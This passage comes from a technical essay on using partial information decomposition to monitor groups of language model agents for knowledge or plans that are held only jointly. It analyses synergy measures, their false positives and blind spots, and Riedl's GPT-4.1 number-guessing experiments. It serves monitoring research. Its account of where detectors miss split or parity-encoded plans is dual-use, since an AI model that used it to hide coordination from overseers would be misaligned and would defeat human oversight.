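| Two-agent parity | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three steps, one encrypted | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it the north gate at night? | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Package in room A, B or C | 0.92 and 0.92 | 1.58 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two 90% reliable reports | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.74 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

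In the package example, the definitions give synergy values across the whole range. BROJA gives zero, as in the split plan, because the location determines both agents' reports. This result is a little uncomfortable, because only the two agents together can establish that the package is in room A.

BROJA never gives more synergy than I_min, and I_min never gives more than MMI. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that BROJA gives the lowest synergy of any continuous, non-negative measure that meets their assumption about unique information, and both I_min and MMI meet it. I_min's synergy can't exceed MMI's because averaging the smaller value for each outcome never gives more than the smaller of the two averages.

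### What to report for two agents

Bertschinger and colleagues also showed that, among the measures that meet their assumption, only BROJA ensures that looking at each agent separately is never enough to establish synergy. This is the best argument for BROJA, because evidence of knowledge held only jointly should come from the joint records. I_min and MMI fail this condition on the split plan, where they give a full bit of synergy based on the separate relations alone.

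BROJA also has a weakness, which is that it can count ordinary corroboration as synergy. In the example of the two 90% reliable reports, the agents are equally good at any task that depends on the gate, so neither has unique information, and BROJA counts the whole gain from comparing their reports as synergy. But neither agent hid anything, and each alone can name the gate correctly nine times out of ten. A BROJA value of 0.21 bits could come from corroboration like this or from a small parity plan.

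For two agents, a tester should report I₁, I₂ and I₁₂, the range of synergy they imply, and BROJA's synergy if a single figure is needed. BROJA can distinguish the split plan from the plan with an encrypted step, but the range alone can't, because it is 0 to 1 bit for both. The three totals show how much each agent already knew, which BROJA's synergy leaves out. If the range's lower limit is above zero, the finding of synergy doesn't depend on which non-negative definition the tester prefers.

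Many papers report only the top of the range of possible synergy values. Riedl used MMI for the pair test in the number-guessing game. The target in that test is a pair of actions, not a single Gaussian number, so Barrett's justification doesn't apply. Riedl also ran a check with a second redundancy measure, which is better than relying on MMI alone, but a reader would still need the three totals to know how much the synergy value could vary between definitions.

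Barrett shows that simple addition can produce a positive lower limit on synergy, so even a positive limit doesn't imply anything as elaborate as a parity plan. Suppose the target is the sum of two uncorrelated Gaussian quantities and some noise, and has a correlation of 0.5 with each quantity. Each quantity provides about 0.21 bits of information about the target and the two together provide 0.5, so there is at least 0.08 bits of synergy. Barrett attributes the excess to the logarithm in the definition of information. If information were defined as reduction in variance, the two separate contributions would add up exactly to the joint one. A group whose members' contributions are added together can therefore show synergy about the total without any coordination.

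### Three or more agents

With more than two agents, redundancy can occur between groups as well as individuals. Each atom's label lists the smallest groups able to supply its information. For example, the label {1}{23} stands for information that agent 1 has on its own and that agents 2 and 3 have only jointly. No group in a label may contain another, because if agent 1 has the information, any group that includes agent 1 has it too.

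These labels describe the plans already discussed. Three-agent parity is pure {123}. A secret that any two of three agents can recover is {12}{13}{23}. If agents 1 and 2 hold a parity plan and agent 3 is an orchestrator that knows it, the label is {3}{12}.

Williams and Beer arrange the labels in a redundancy lattice, a partial ordering with {1}{2}{3} at the bottom and {123} at the top. The redundancy of the groups in a label α, written I_∩(α), includes everything in the labels below it. The tester therefore finds each atom Π(α) by working upwards and subtracting what has already been counted:

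Π(α) = I_∩(α) − Σ Π(β), summed over all labels β below α

For two agents, this is the familiar calculation of redundancy first, then the unique parts, then synergy. Once a tester has a redundancy function that works for any collection of groups, every atom follows. The trouble is how many atoms there are:

| Agents | Equations from mutual information | Atoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
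| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

The definition has to determine one unknown quantity for two agents and more than 7.8 million for six. With eight agents, a full decomposition would have more than 5 × 10²² atoms, so computing one is infeasible even for a small team.

A tester who wants to know whether the group has information that no member has doesn't need all of this. The relevant quantity is the total of all atoms whose labels contain no single agent, such as {12} or {12}{13}. There are eight of these for three agents. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, call their total source-level synergy. If no atom is negative, the range for two agents carries over to any number:

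max(0, I_all − Σᵢ Iᵢ) ≤ source-level synergy ≤ I_all − maxᵢ Iᵢ

The lower limit holds because adding up what the agents know individually counts every other atom at least once. The upper limit holds because everything the best-informed agent knows lies in those other atoms. Computing both limits for ten agents takes only eleven mutual informations. However, the range between them can be wide. In Griffith's example, three agents all know two bits of a target and hold the third bit as a parity. The range there is 0 to 1 bit, and the intended answer is 1.

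BROJA can't narrow this range because it is defined only for two sources. A tester can treat one agent as the first source and the rest of the group as the second, but BROJA then measures only the information that neither that agent nor the rest of the group has alone. This leaves out anything the rest can work out among themselves.

### Why no definition has every desirable property

Besides the practical problem of having so many atoms, there is a logical problem. *Reconsidering unique information* contains a well-known example of it, which the parcel delivery can illustrate. One agent knows the gate, another knows the time, and a third knows whether the delivery will meet the guard, who stands at the north gate in the morning and the south gate at night. The target is all three facts. Any two of them determine the third, so the three agents together have only 2 bits of information.

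Any two of the agents hold independent facts that together determine the whole target, so by the independent identity property they have no redundancy. Each agent therefore has 1 bit that no other agent has alone. These atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2 bits. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) proves this and places the three bits in {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}.

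I_min avoids the contradiction, but only by counting the gate, the time and the meeting with the guard as the same information. It gives 1 bit that all three agents share and 1 bit available to any pair, for a total of 2 bits.

Matthias and colleagues showed that the contradiction needs only three assumptions: atoms are never negative, independent facts have no redundancy, and relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the answer. It arises whenever there are three or more sources. BROJA satisfies all three assumptions for two sources, which is another reason to prefer it for pairs.

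Matthias and colleagues' main theorem also applies to two sources, and it replaces the assumption about independent facts with the chain rule. For ordinary mutual information, the chain rule says that the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part once the first is known. They prove that no PID can have non-negative atoms, obey this rule for redundancy and be unaffected by relabelling.

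The split plan is enough to show why, if the target consists of the gate and whether the delivery will meet the guard.

- Starting with the gate, the agents have no redundancy because one of them knows nothing about it. Once the gate is known, the agent who knew it has nothing to add about the guard, so there is still no redundancy. The total is 0.
- Starting with the guard, neither agent knows anything alone, so redundancy is 0. Once it is known whether the delivery will meet the guard, each agent can work out the gate, one directly and the other from the time. That is 1 bit of redundancy, and the total is 1.

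The two calculations concern the same target with its parts listed in a different order, so they should give the same answer. In place of full non-negativity, the proof can assume just that an agent with no information about a target shares none with anyone, and that two agents who both know the target completely share all of it.

BROJA and I_min don't satisfy the chain rule, so a tester can't measure synergy for each step of a plan and add up the results. With BROJA, the split plan has no synergy about the gate and the time together but one bit about meeting the guard.

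Lyu and colleagues go further and argue that the problem lies in how the atoms are labelled. They construct two systems, each with a three-bit target and three agents who hold three bits each. In both systems, a different agent knows each target bit, and the other two agents can recover that bit only by combining what they hold. Judged by who can recover what, both systems have 1 bit in each of the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}. But the total information about the target is 3 bits in the first system, where the target bits are independent, and 2 bits in the second, where the third target bit is always the exclusive-or of the other two. No formula that takes only the atoms as input could give both totals.

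This argument depends on giving each label the full entropy of the target bits that fit it, and a defender of PID can reject that step. I_min's atoms always add up to the joint total, so I_min must give the two systems different atoms. The example still rules out reading the atoms as a list of which agents can recover which pieces of a plan, which is the reading a monitor would most want.

### Ways around the impossibility results

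One response is to give up a property. Matthias and colleagues think invariance under relabelling should be the last property to give up, since uncertainty about tomorrow's weather shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They are more willing to give up the chain rule, as BROJA does, or the independent identity property.

A measure called shared exclusions allows negative atoms. It defines redundancy as the information in what both agents know to be true. If one agent knows that the gate is north and the other knows that the time is morning, both know that at least one of those statements is true. This rules out one of the four combinations, the south gate at night, and gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, of redundancy. In the parity plan, suppose both agents hold a 0. Both know that at least one of the bits is 0, which leaves three possible pairs of bits, only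 one of which matches. This shared knowledge lowers the probability of the correct answer, that the bits match, from a half to a third, so redundancy is negative, at about −0.58 bits.

This is a coherent idea of shared knowledge, close to the one in epistemic logic, but it isn't much help in finding parity plans. Putting these redundancies into the equation for synergy gives the same synergy, about 0.42 bits, for the split plan and the two-agent parity plan. The parity result also falls outside the range derived above, which holds only if no atom is negative.

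Another response is to let the atoms add up to something other than the joint total, as Artemy Kolchinsky's proposed decomposition does. Matthias and colleagues object that the parts would then lose their meaning. An agent's information is either available from the other agent or not, so the redundant and unique parts have to add up to what the agent knows.

Lyu and colleagues prefer to change the structure. For the special case in which the target is the three sources themselves, they treat the three problematic atoms as one linked contribution and subtract one copy of it, which corrects the total from 3 bits to 2. For the general case, they suggest structures that record relations between atoms, such as hypergraphs, but don't supply a finished replacement. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) abandons the lattice and defines unique and synergistic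 information for many sources directly. The paper tests these measures on the Ising model, a standard physical model of magnetism, which has many interacting parts but is otherwise very different from a group of language models.

These results affect claims about how a group's extra knowledge is divided up, but not the mutual informations or the conclusion that the group knows more than its best-informed member. For more than two agents, a tester can rely more on the range for source-level synergy than on the value of any one atom.

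### Cheaper summaries and what they hide

Several simpler quantities avoid the need for a definition of redundancy. The simplest is whole minus sum:

I_all − Σᵢ Iᵢ

If atoms can't be negative, a positive value proves that there is some synergy. Synergy may still be present when the value is zero or negative, because redundancy can cancel it, as it does in the plan with an encrypted step. The problem grows with the size of the group. A large team with a shared briefing could hold a sizeable parity plan and still have a strongly negative score.

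Interaction information, the older quantity that Williams and Beer set out to explain, is the same as whole minus sum for two agents:

I(X₁; Y | X₂) − I(X₁; Y)

With three agents, the measure becomes the difference between two such terms, one calculated with the third agent's record known and one without it. It then fails as a test for synergy. Williams and Beer calculate that it is +1 bit for three-agent parity and also +1 bit when all three agents hold a copy of the same bit, so a tester using it couldn't tell a plan that no pair of agents knows from a plan that every agent knows.

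O-information is a popular choice for larger systems. For n variables Z₁ to Zₙ, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z₁, …, Zₙ) + Σᵢ [ H(Zᵢ) − H(all variables except Zᵢ) ]

O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. It has no target and treats every variable alike, so a tester looking for a plan must include the plan as one of the variables. In three-agent parity, the agents' bits are independent of one another, so O-information for those bits alone is exactly 0. With the gate included it is −2 bits, though the agents hold only 1 bit about the gate, so its size isn't the amount of hidden knowledge. Like whole minus sum, O-information is a balance between redundancy and synergy, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes it as a net measure that does not disentangle the two. For example, if three variables form an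 exclusive-or and three unrelated ones are copies of a single bit, O-information for all six is −1 + 1 = 0.

Gutknecht and colleagues propose two averages that they call Shannon invariants, because anyone can calculate them from ordinary entropies and they are the same under every definition of the atoms. The average degree of redundancy is the number of individual agents from which a typical piece of the information is available:

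r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I_all

The average degree of vulnerability is the number of agents whose removal would each make a typical piece unavailable:

v̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other agents) / I_all

The number of entropies needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents. If r̄ is below 1 and no atom is negative, there must be some source-level synergy. This is the same condition as a positive whole minus sum, so r̄ is no better at detecting synergy that redundancy cancels out. What v̄ adds is some information about which agents the group depends on:

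| Plan | r̄ | v̄ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both of two agents know it | 2 | 0 |
| Split between two agents | 1 | 1 |
| Three steps, one encrypted | 1 | 1 |
| Two-agent parity | 0 | 2 |
| Three-agent parity | 0 | 3 |
| Any two of three agents can recover it | 0 | 0 |

For two agents, v̄ always equals 2 − r̄, so it adds no information, and neither average can distinguish the split plan from the plan with an encrypted step. With three agents, v̄ becomes useful. Three-agent parity and the plan that any two agents can recover both have an r̄ of 0 and a whole minus sum of 1 bit, but v̄ is 3 for parity and 0 for the other plan. This difference matters to someone who wants to disrupt the plan as well as detect it, because removing any one agent destroys the group's knowledge of the parity plan, while the remaining two agents can still recover the other plan.

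## Estimating synergy from behaviour and ruling out false positives

The examples so far used known probabilities. With real agents, a tester has to estimate the probabilities from a log of the agents' actions, which may cover only a dozen or so rounds. Two agents that ignore each other can then appear to have synergy because the log is short or because each agent tends to repeat itself.

### From a log of actions to a score

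In Riedl's number-guessing game, ten agents each guess a number every round, so the log is a table with one row per round and one column per agent. Turning such a log into a synergy score takes six steps.

1. Choose a time lag ℓ, the number of rounds between the sources and the target. Riedl used one round. A 15-round log contains 14 pairs of rounds at that lag, but only five at a lag of ten.
2. Sort the actions into a few categories. Riedl split them at the median, so that each guess became "low" or "high".
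3. Count how often each combination of current and later categories occurs, and use the frequencies as probabilities.
4. Compute the mutual informations and, if the test needs one, the PID.
5. Correct the result for the bias that comes from having few observations.
6. Repeat the calculation on surrogate data (logs shuffled or shifted to destroy one kind of structure) and compare.

Riedl applied this procedure to two tests from the theory of emergence that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reconciling emergences*. The theory calls a feature of a group emergent if it predicts the group's future in a way that no single member does. Because the theory concerns only prediction, a feature can be emergent even if the members don't interact.

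One test measures emergence capacity, which is the synergy that two agents' current actions have about their joint next actions:

Syn( Xᵢ,ₜ , Xⱼ,ₜ ; (Xᵢ,ₜ₊ℓ , Xⱼ,ₜ₊ℓ) )

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature if and only if this kind of synergy is positive. Riedl computed the synergy for all 45 pairs in a group of ten and took the median. The median is reasonable for describing a group's general style, but a plan held by a single pair would hardly affect it.

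The other test, the practical criterion, is the earlier comparison between a group summary V and the individual agents, written here for any lag:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ)

A positive Ψ shows that V is emergent under any PID that meets a few conditions, such as non-negative synergy. A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the formula double-counts shared information.

The double counting gets worse as groups grow. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, tested a partial remedy that adds back the information R that all n agents share:

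Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) R

The average score rose from −1.39 to 0.66 for ten simulated birds circling in a rigid formation, with the centre of the flock as V, and from −0.01 to 0.98 for schools of ten real fish. In Griffith's example of two shared bits and a parity, the remedy raises the score from −3 to −3 + 2 × 2 = 1, the intended answer.

This correction requires the tester to choose a definition of redundancy. Sas and colleagues used MMI, which gives the largest redundancy that non-negative atoms allow and so the largest correction. A positive corrected score therefore no longer guarantees synergy under every definition. When they also added back the information shared by smaller subgroups, the rigid flock scored higher than the loosely coordinated one, reversing the original order.

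### Two agents that never interact

Unconnected agents that repeat their own actions can show synergy. For example, two such agents might each hold a random bit and almost always keep it from one round to the next. Over a very long log, each bit is 0 half the time.

As changes become very rare, the numbers approach those of the split plan, and emergence capacity approaches a full bit under I_min or MMI. Even if each agent changes its bit in one round out of ten, the score is still 0.53 bits. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) criticises a measure called S_max for this kind of result. For two sources, S_max gives the same synergy as I_min.

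Under BROJA the score is zero, however often the agents change their bits, because BROJA's atoms are additive for independent systems. Two unconnected agents that each predict only themselves therefore contribute only unique information. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) extends BROJA's idea to several targets at once and tests it on a system in which each of two parts predicts only its own next value. It reports no higher-order information there, apart from a small amount which it attributes to numerical error, but does report some in an exclusive-or system. A tester can therefore remove this false positive for emergence capacity by choosing BROJA or a measure like it.

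The practical criterion has no such way out. Let V be the sum of the two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, and because the bits hardly ever change, the current sum gives all 1.5 bits about the next one. Someone who knows only one agent's bit still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the sum, so each agent alone gives 0.5 bits. The score is

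Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits

Ψ uses only mutual information, so every definition of redundancy gives the same result. The two bits do have synergy about their sum, but the observer created it by adding them.

The problem gets worse with more agents. With ten such agents, the score is about 1.9 bits, or about 0.5 bits if the tester sorts the sum into two categories. Adding back shared information by MMI raises the 1.9 bits to 2.6, because the agents each know the same amount about the sum and MMI treats these equal amounts as shared.

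### Choosing surrogate data

The tester can't treat a positive score as evidence of coordination without knowing what unconnected agents with the same habits would score. To estimate this with a time shift, the tester slides one agent's column of actions down by a random number of rounds and moves the entries that fall off the end back to the top. This preserves the agent's pattern of behaviour, but its actions no longer line up with those of the other agents.

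Rosas and colleagues describe a system with a genuine joint pattern, in which the parts change at random but the parity of the whole tends to stay the same. Suppose there are two such agents and their parity changes very rarely, so that over a long log it is even half the time and odd half the time. Neither agent's bit then predicts anything on its own. The table compares these agents with the independent pair in the limit of very rare changes. It assumes long logs, uses I_min or MMI for emergence capacity, and takes the sum of the bits as V.

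| Log | Independent pair: emergence capacity | Independent pair: Ψ | Persistent parity: emergence capacity | Persistent parity: Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent shifted in time | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds shuffled in blocks of two | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Rounds shuffled singly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the time shift separates the two pairs. It leaves the independent pair's scores unchanged, so they don't look significant, and it reduces the other pair's scores to zero. Shuffling single rounds destroys each agent's tendency to repeat itself as well as any link between the agents, so both pairs look significant. Shuffling in blocks of two keeps about half of the transitions. Subtracting that result from the independent pair's emergence capacity would still leave 0.74 bits of apparent synergy.

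This affects how to interpret Riedl's results, because the paper's main text describes time shifts that preserve each agent's dynamics, but the appendix describes shuffling the rounds for all agents together, in blocks of two. Riedl took other precautions against repetition, such as removing each agent's linear trend over time. That helps when agents drift steadily up or down, but it would make little difference for the independent pair, whose bits have no trend.

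Riedl also combined the p-values from hundreds of groups with Fisher's method, which can detect an effect too weak to show in any one group. The method is just as sensitive to a small flaw in the surrogates if the flaw recurs in every group.

Riedl also shuffled guesses among the agents within each round to test whether it matters which agent does what. This leaves the group's total unchanged in every round, so it can't alter how well the total predicts itself. It also leaves a two-agent parity intact, because swapping two bits doesn't change whether they match. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the target, which breaks every link between sources and target. If a score is higher than the scores from shuffled targets, the sources probably have some information about the target, but that information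 could come entirely from habits.

Time shifts have their own problem with short logs. In a 15-round log, a tester can shift one agent relative to another in only 14 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for a pair is 1 in 15, or about 0.07. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the real log scores higher than every shifted one.

Shared influences are a bigger problem. In the guessing game, all the agents get the same "too high" or "too low" feedback after each round, which may make them move together. A time shift destroys that alignment just as it would destroy secret coordination, so it can't distinguish the two. Riedl therefore built a baseline from simulated agents that each follow a simple binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range, without trying to coordinate. This is a better comparison when the tester can say how an uncoordinated agent would respond to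 the feedback, which is easier in a guessing game than in most real work.

### Bias in short logs

Even agents that toss fair coins will seem to have information about the future in a short log, because some combinations come up more often than others by luck. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) demonstrates this with 5,000 simulations of a system that carried no information, for which the average estimate was nevertheless above zero. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give a first-order formula for the excess:

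bias ≈ (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2)

The bias in an estimate of mutual information is about (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where Kx and Ky are the numbers of categories of the two variables and N is the number of observations. To see how this affects emergence capacity, suppose two agents toss coins and the tester records 15 transitions between rounds. The agents' current actions form four combinations, and so do their next actions, so the bias in their joint information is 3 × 3 / (2 × 15 × 0.69), or about 0.43 bits. One agent's current action has only two possible values, so the bias for one agent alone is 1 × 3 / (2 × 15 × 0.69), or about 0.14 bits.

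Pure noise would give roughly 0.14 to 0.29 bits of false synergy, based on the limits from the previous section. The lower limit is 0.43 − 0.14 − 0.14, or about 0.14 bits using unrounded values, and the upper limit is 0.43 − 0.14 = 0.29 bits.

The formula is rough at this size because there are only 15 observations for the table's 16 cells. An exact average over all possible coin outcomes gives 0.53 bits jointly and 0.19 bits per agent, which puts the false synergy between 0.15 and 0.34 bits.

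Sampling bias affects synergy more than redundancy because only synergy depends on the full joint table. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) studies this bias in recordings of neurons. If each source has R categories, the target has S, and there are N observations, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to SR²/N, and the bias in redundancy at most in proportion to SR/N. In some of the paper's simulations, true redundancy was larger than true synergy, but uncorrected estimates from few observations made synergy look larger.

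The practical criterion errs in the opposite direction in large groups. When every variable has two categories, each mutual information estimate is biased upward by about 0.05 bits after 15 transitions. The formula adds one such term and, for ten agents, subtracts ten, so noise alone gives a score of about −0.43 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* notes that researchers often correct the score by comparing it with a permuted log, which raises it here. But the proof that a positive score is sufficient applies to Ψ, not to the corrected score. A positive corrected score shows only that the real log scored higher than its surrogates, so it can be no more reliable than those surrogates.

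### Corrections and their costs

The Miller–Madow correction, one of two that Riedl used, adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each estimated entropy, where K is the number of cells that contain at least one observation. It works well when most possible cells have been filled. After 15 transitions of pure noise, about six of the 16 cells are still empty on average, and the correction removes only about 0.15 of the false 0.53 bits. Counting every cell instead overcorrects when some combinations can never occur, as Panzeri and Treves point out.

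Riedl's main analyses used the Jeffreys correction, which adds half an observation to every cell. This prevents the tester from treating a combination as impossible just because it hasn't happened, but it also makes the whole table look more random. With 16 cells, it adds eight imaginary observations to perhaps 15 real ones. Suppose the current pair of actions always determines the next pair, and each of the four pairs starts four of 16 transitions. The true joint information is 2 bits, but the corrected estimate is about 0.8. The correction therefore reduces false positives partly by making real effects harder to detect.

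Lorenz and colleagues tested two further corrections. Quadratic extrapolation recalculates the score on half and then a quarter of the data, and uses the trend to predict the score for an unlimited amount. Shuffle subtraction scrambles the link between sources and target, then subtracts whatever information remains. Extrapolation tends to leave synergy slightly too high and shuffle subtraction slightly too low, so using both gives a rough range for the true value. A weighted combination of the two did best. Shuffle subtraction can be badly wrong when many combinations are impossible, as they are for agents with strong habits, because shuffling fills table cells that the real agents never could.

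In simulations with separate trials, these corrections worked, as a rule of thumb, when N was greater than 4SR². For two binary sources and a four-valued target, that means more than 64 observations, over four times as many as in the 15-transition example. For a log of actions, 64 is probably too low, because successive rounds from one run are less informative than separate trials. An agent that rarely changes what it does gives nearly the same observation each round.

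The same rule shows why testers choose so few categories. With three categories per agent, the joint target has nine values and the number of observations required rises from 64 to 324. Riedl repeated the main analyses with three categories as a check, but in a short game this check has much less data per cell than the main analyses.

Using only two categories has drawbacks too. A median split treats a guess just above the middle and the highest guess in the game as the same action, so it can hide a pattern in which agents make small adjustments to balance each other. It can also create synergy. Two agents whose exact guesses both reveal the next outcome have redundant information, but once the tester reduces each guess to "low" or "high", each record may be only a partial clue and the two may be more informative together. Riedl acknowledges that two categories might inflate synergy this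 way. Panzeri and Treves suggest increasing the number of categories until the corrected information stops changing much, which is a good approach when there is enough data.

### Behaviour that changes during a run

All these calculations treat the rounds of a run as samples from one fixed pattern of behaviour. Agents that are learning, or narrowing down a search, don't behave that way. Suppose two agents ignore each other and their own past, and each plays "high" 90% of the time in the first half of a long run and "low" 90% of the time in the second. If the tester puts all the rounds in one table, each agent's current action is a clue to which half of the run it is, and so to what both agents will do next. The two actions together indicate the half more reliably than either alone, and this gain appears as about 0.15 bits of synergy under I_min, MMI and BROJA alike.

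Time shifts don't solve this. Under BROJA, moving one agent's log by a quarter of the run removes the synergy completely, so a change that both agents happened to undergo would look like coordination in the comparison. Removing a linear trend only partly helps, because subtracting a straight line doesn't fully remove a sudden switch halfway through the run.

The length of a run can also depend on how the agents behave. In the guessing game, a group stops once it succeeds, so successful groups have shorter logs with more sampling bias, while failing groups have more time to develop patterns. Comparing the raw synergy of successful and failing groups would mix these effects with any real difference. Riedl therefore also calculated synergy from only the first 10 or 15 rounds. This makes the logs more comparable but leaves very few observations per group, and about 23% of the groups had finished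 before round ten.

A tester who can repeat the task many times can do better by counting across runs instead of along them. With 200 runs, the tester can compare what two agents did in round five with what they did in round six, which gives 200 separate observations of the same stage of the game. That is well above the 64 needed for two binary sources, and changes over the course of a run no longer matter. The agents must have comparable roles in every run, and the runs must not differ in a way that affects both agents. For example, a hidden number that is high in half the runs and low in the others can create false synergy, just as the switch halfway through did. The tester should keep the number fixed or analyse the two sets of runs separately.

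## Experiments on language model agents in a number-guessing game

Riedl's number-guessing study (ICLR 2026) is the main attempt to measure synergy in groups of language model agents. It found signs of joint information in all three conditions, but the signs were strongest in the groups that coordinated least, and none of the groups had a plan for the tests to detect.

### The game

Each of the ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to the hidden target. The agents receive only shared "too high" or "too low" feedback. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how large the group is.

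Riedl's project page illustrates the difficulty with a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all reason alike will alternate between the two forever. To win, they have to guess differently even though they all receive the same feedback. For example, five could guess 5 and five could guess 6.

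Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, varying the group size and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half. Randomness probably helps because it stops the agents from all making the same guess.

The main experiment used groups of ten at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

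- **Plain.** The agents had only the rules, plus advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona.** Each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind.** The agents had personas, and Riedl also asked them to think about what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

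### Measuring the groups

Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target. With a target of 55 and ten agents, an equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 8 counts as +2.5. These deviations add up to the group's error. Riedl then split each variable at the median and compared each round with the next.

Two of the tests are the time-lagged ones from the previous section: the practical criterion (called the group test below) and emergence capacity (called the pair test).

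The triplet test starts with how much three agents' current guesses reveal about the group's next error:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

It then subtracts the information in the most informative pair among the three:

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

Riedl calculated I₃ and G₃ for all 120 triplets of agents in a group and took the medians. If I₃ is high and G₃ is zero, the agents' guesses predict what the group will do next, but adding a third agent to the best pair doesn't improve the prediction.

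By the bias formula in the previous section, random guesses in a 15-round log would give about 0.36 bits for a triplet and 0.15 bits for a pair, so even G₃ would look positive. Riedl corrected for this by subtracting the median score of shuffled logs.

A separate analysis, which doesn't use information theory, tested for lasting differences between agents. It measured whether a statistical model fits the guesses better if each agent has its own average level, or its own rate of change over time.

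### Results with GPT-4.1

The table gives the main results. Except in the pair-test row, the figures are p-values from a rank test of whether the corrected scores tend to be above zero.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group test | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pair test, share of groups with p below 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information, I₃ | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
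| Gain over the best pair, G₃ | 0.026 | near zero | near zero |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions have the capacity for emergence. The group test supports this in every condition, though least clearly with the theory-of-mind prompt. The pair test also gives weaker evidence in that condition. Pooling the p-values from individual groups gave a highly significant result, but the rank test on corrected scores gave a p-value of 0.099 in the theory-of-mind condition, and 0.991 with three categories instead of two.

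This is hard to reconcile with Riedl's project page, which describes the theory-of-mind groups as having "strong, sustained emergence capacity". The measure that distinguishes those groups is I₃, the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error. It was significantly higher than for shuffled guesses with the theory-of-mind prompt, but not in the other two conditions.

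That extra information doesn't look like synergy among three agents, because G₃ was close to zero. It also can't all come from one well-informed agent, because each agent belongs to only 36 of the 120 triplets, too few to raise the median. The most likely explanation is that many of the agents' guesses carry much the same information, since they all respond to the same feedback. Riedl reaches a similar conclusion and calls the stable state "informationally redundant". A G₃ near zero doesn't rule out synergy within pairs, but the pair test found the least such synergy in this condition.

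The plain groups had the opposite profile, with the clearest result on the group test and a small positive G₃ but no detectable I₃. Riedl attributes their G₃ to short-lived correlations and oscillation rather than sustained coordination. A monitor that ranked the groups by synergy would therefore put the least coordinated ones near the top.

Agents differed from one another more in the persona condition than in the plain one, and even more with the theory-of-mind prompt. Neither the presence of particular personas nor the diversity of the group had a significant effect on success or synergy.

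### Synergy and success

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted which groups would succeed, adjusting for the difficulty of the target and for groups that had already finished. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). This means each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27, and vice versa.

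Riedl interprets this as a need for both shared direction and complementary roles, as in human teams. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it consists of a single interaction, in one game, between two quantities calculated from the same few rounds. A further analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by 0.034 through its effect on synergy, with a 95% interval that just reached zero (p = 0.053). It is also awkward that, over full games, the pair test found significant synergy in fewer theory-of-mind groups than in either of the other conditions.

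Some researchers use "synergy" to mean that a team does better than its best member. This is different from synergy in the PID sense, because a group can have plenty of PID synergy and still perform badly. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found no synergy in the team-performance sense. On machine-learning benchmarks, teams of language models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was.

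### One group and six hundred groups

On the group test, about 3.5% of the individual groups (about 21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. But the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition.

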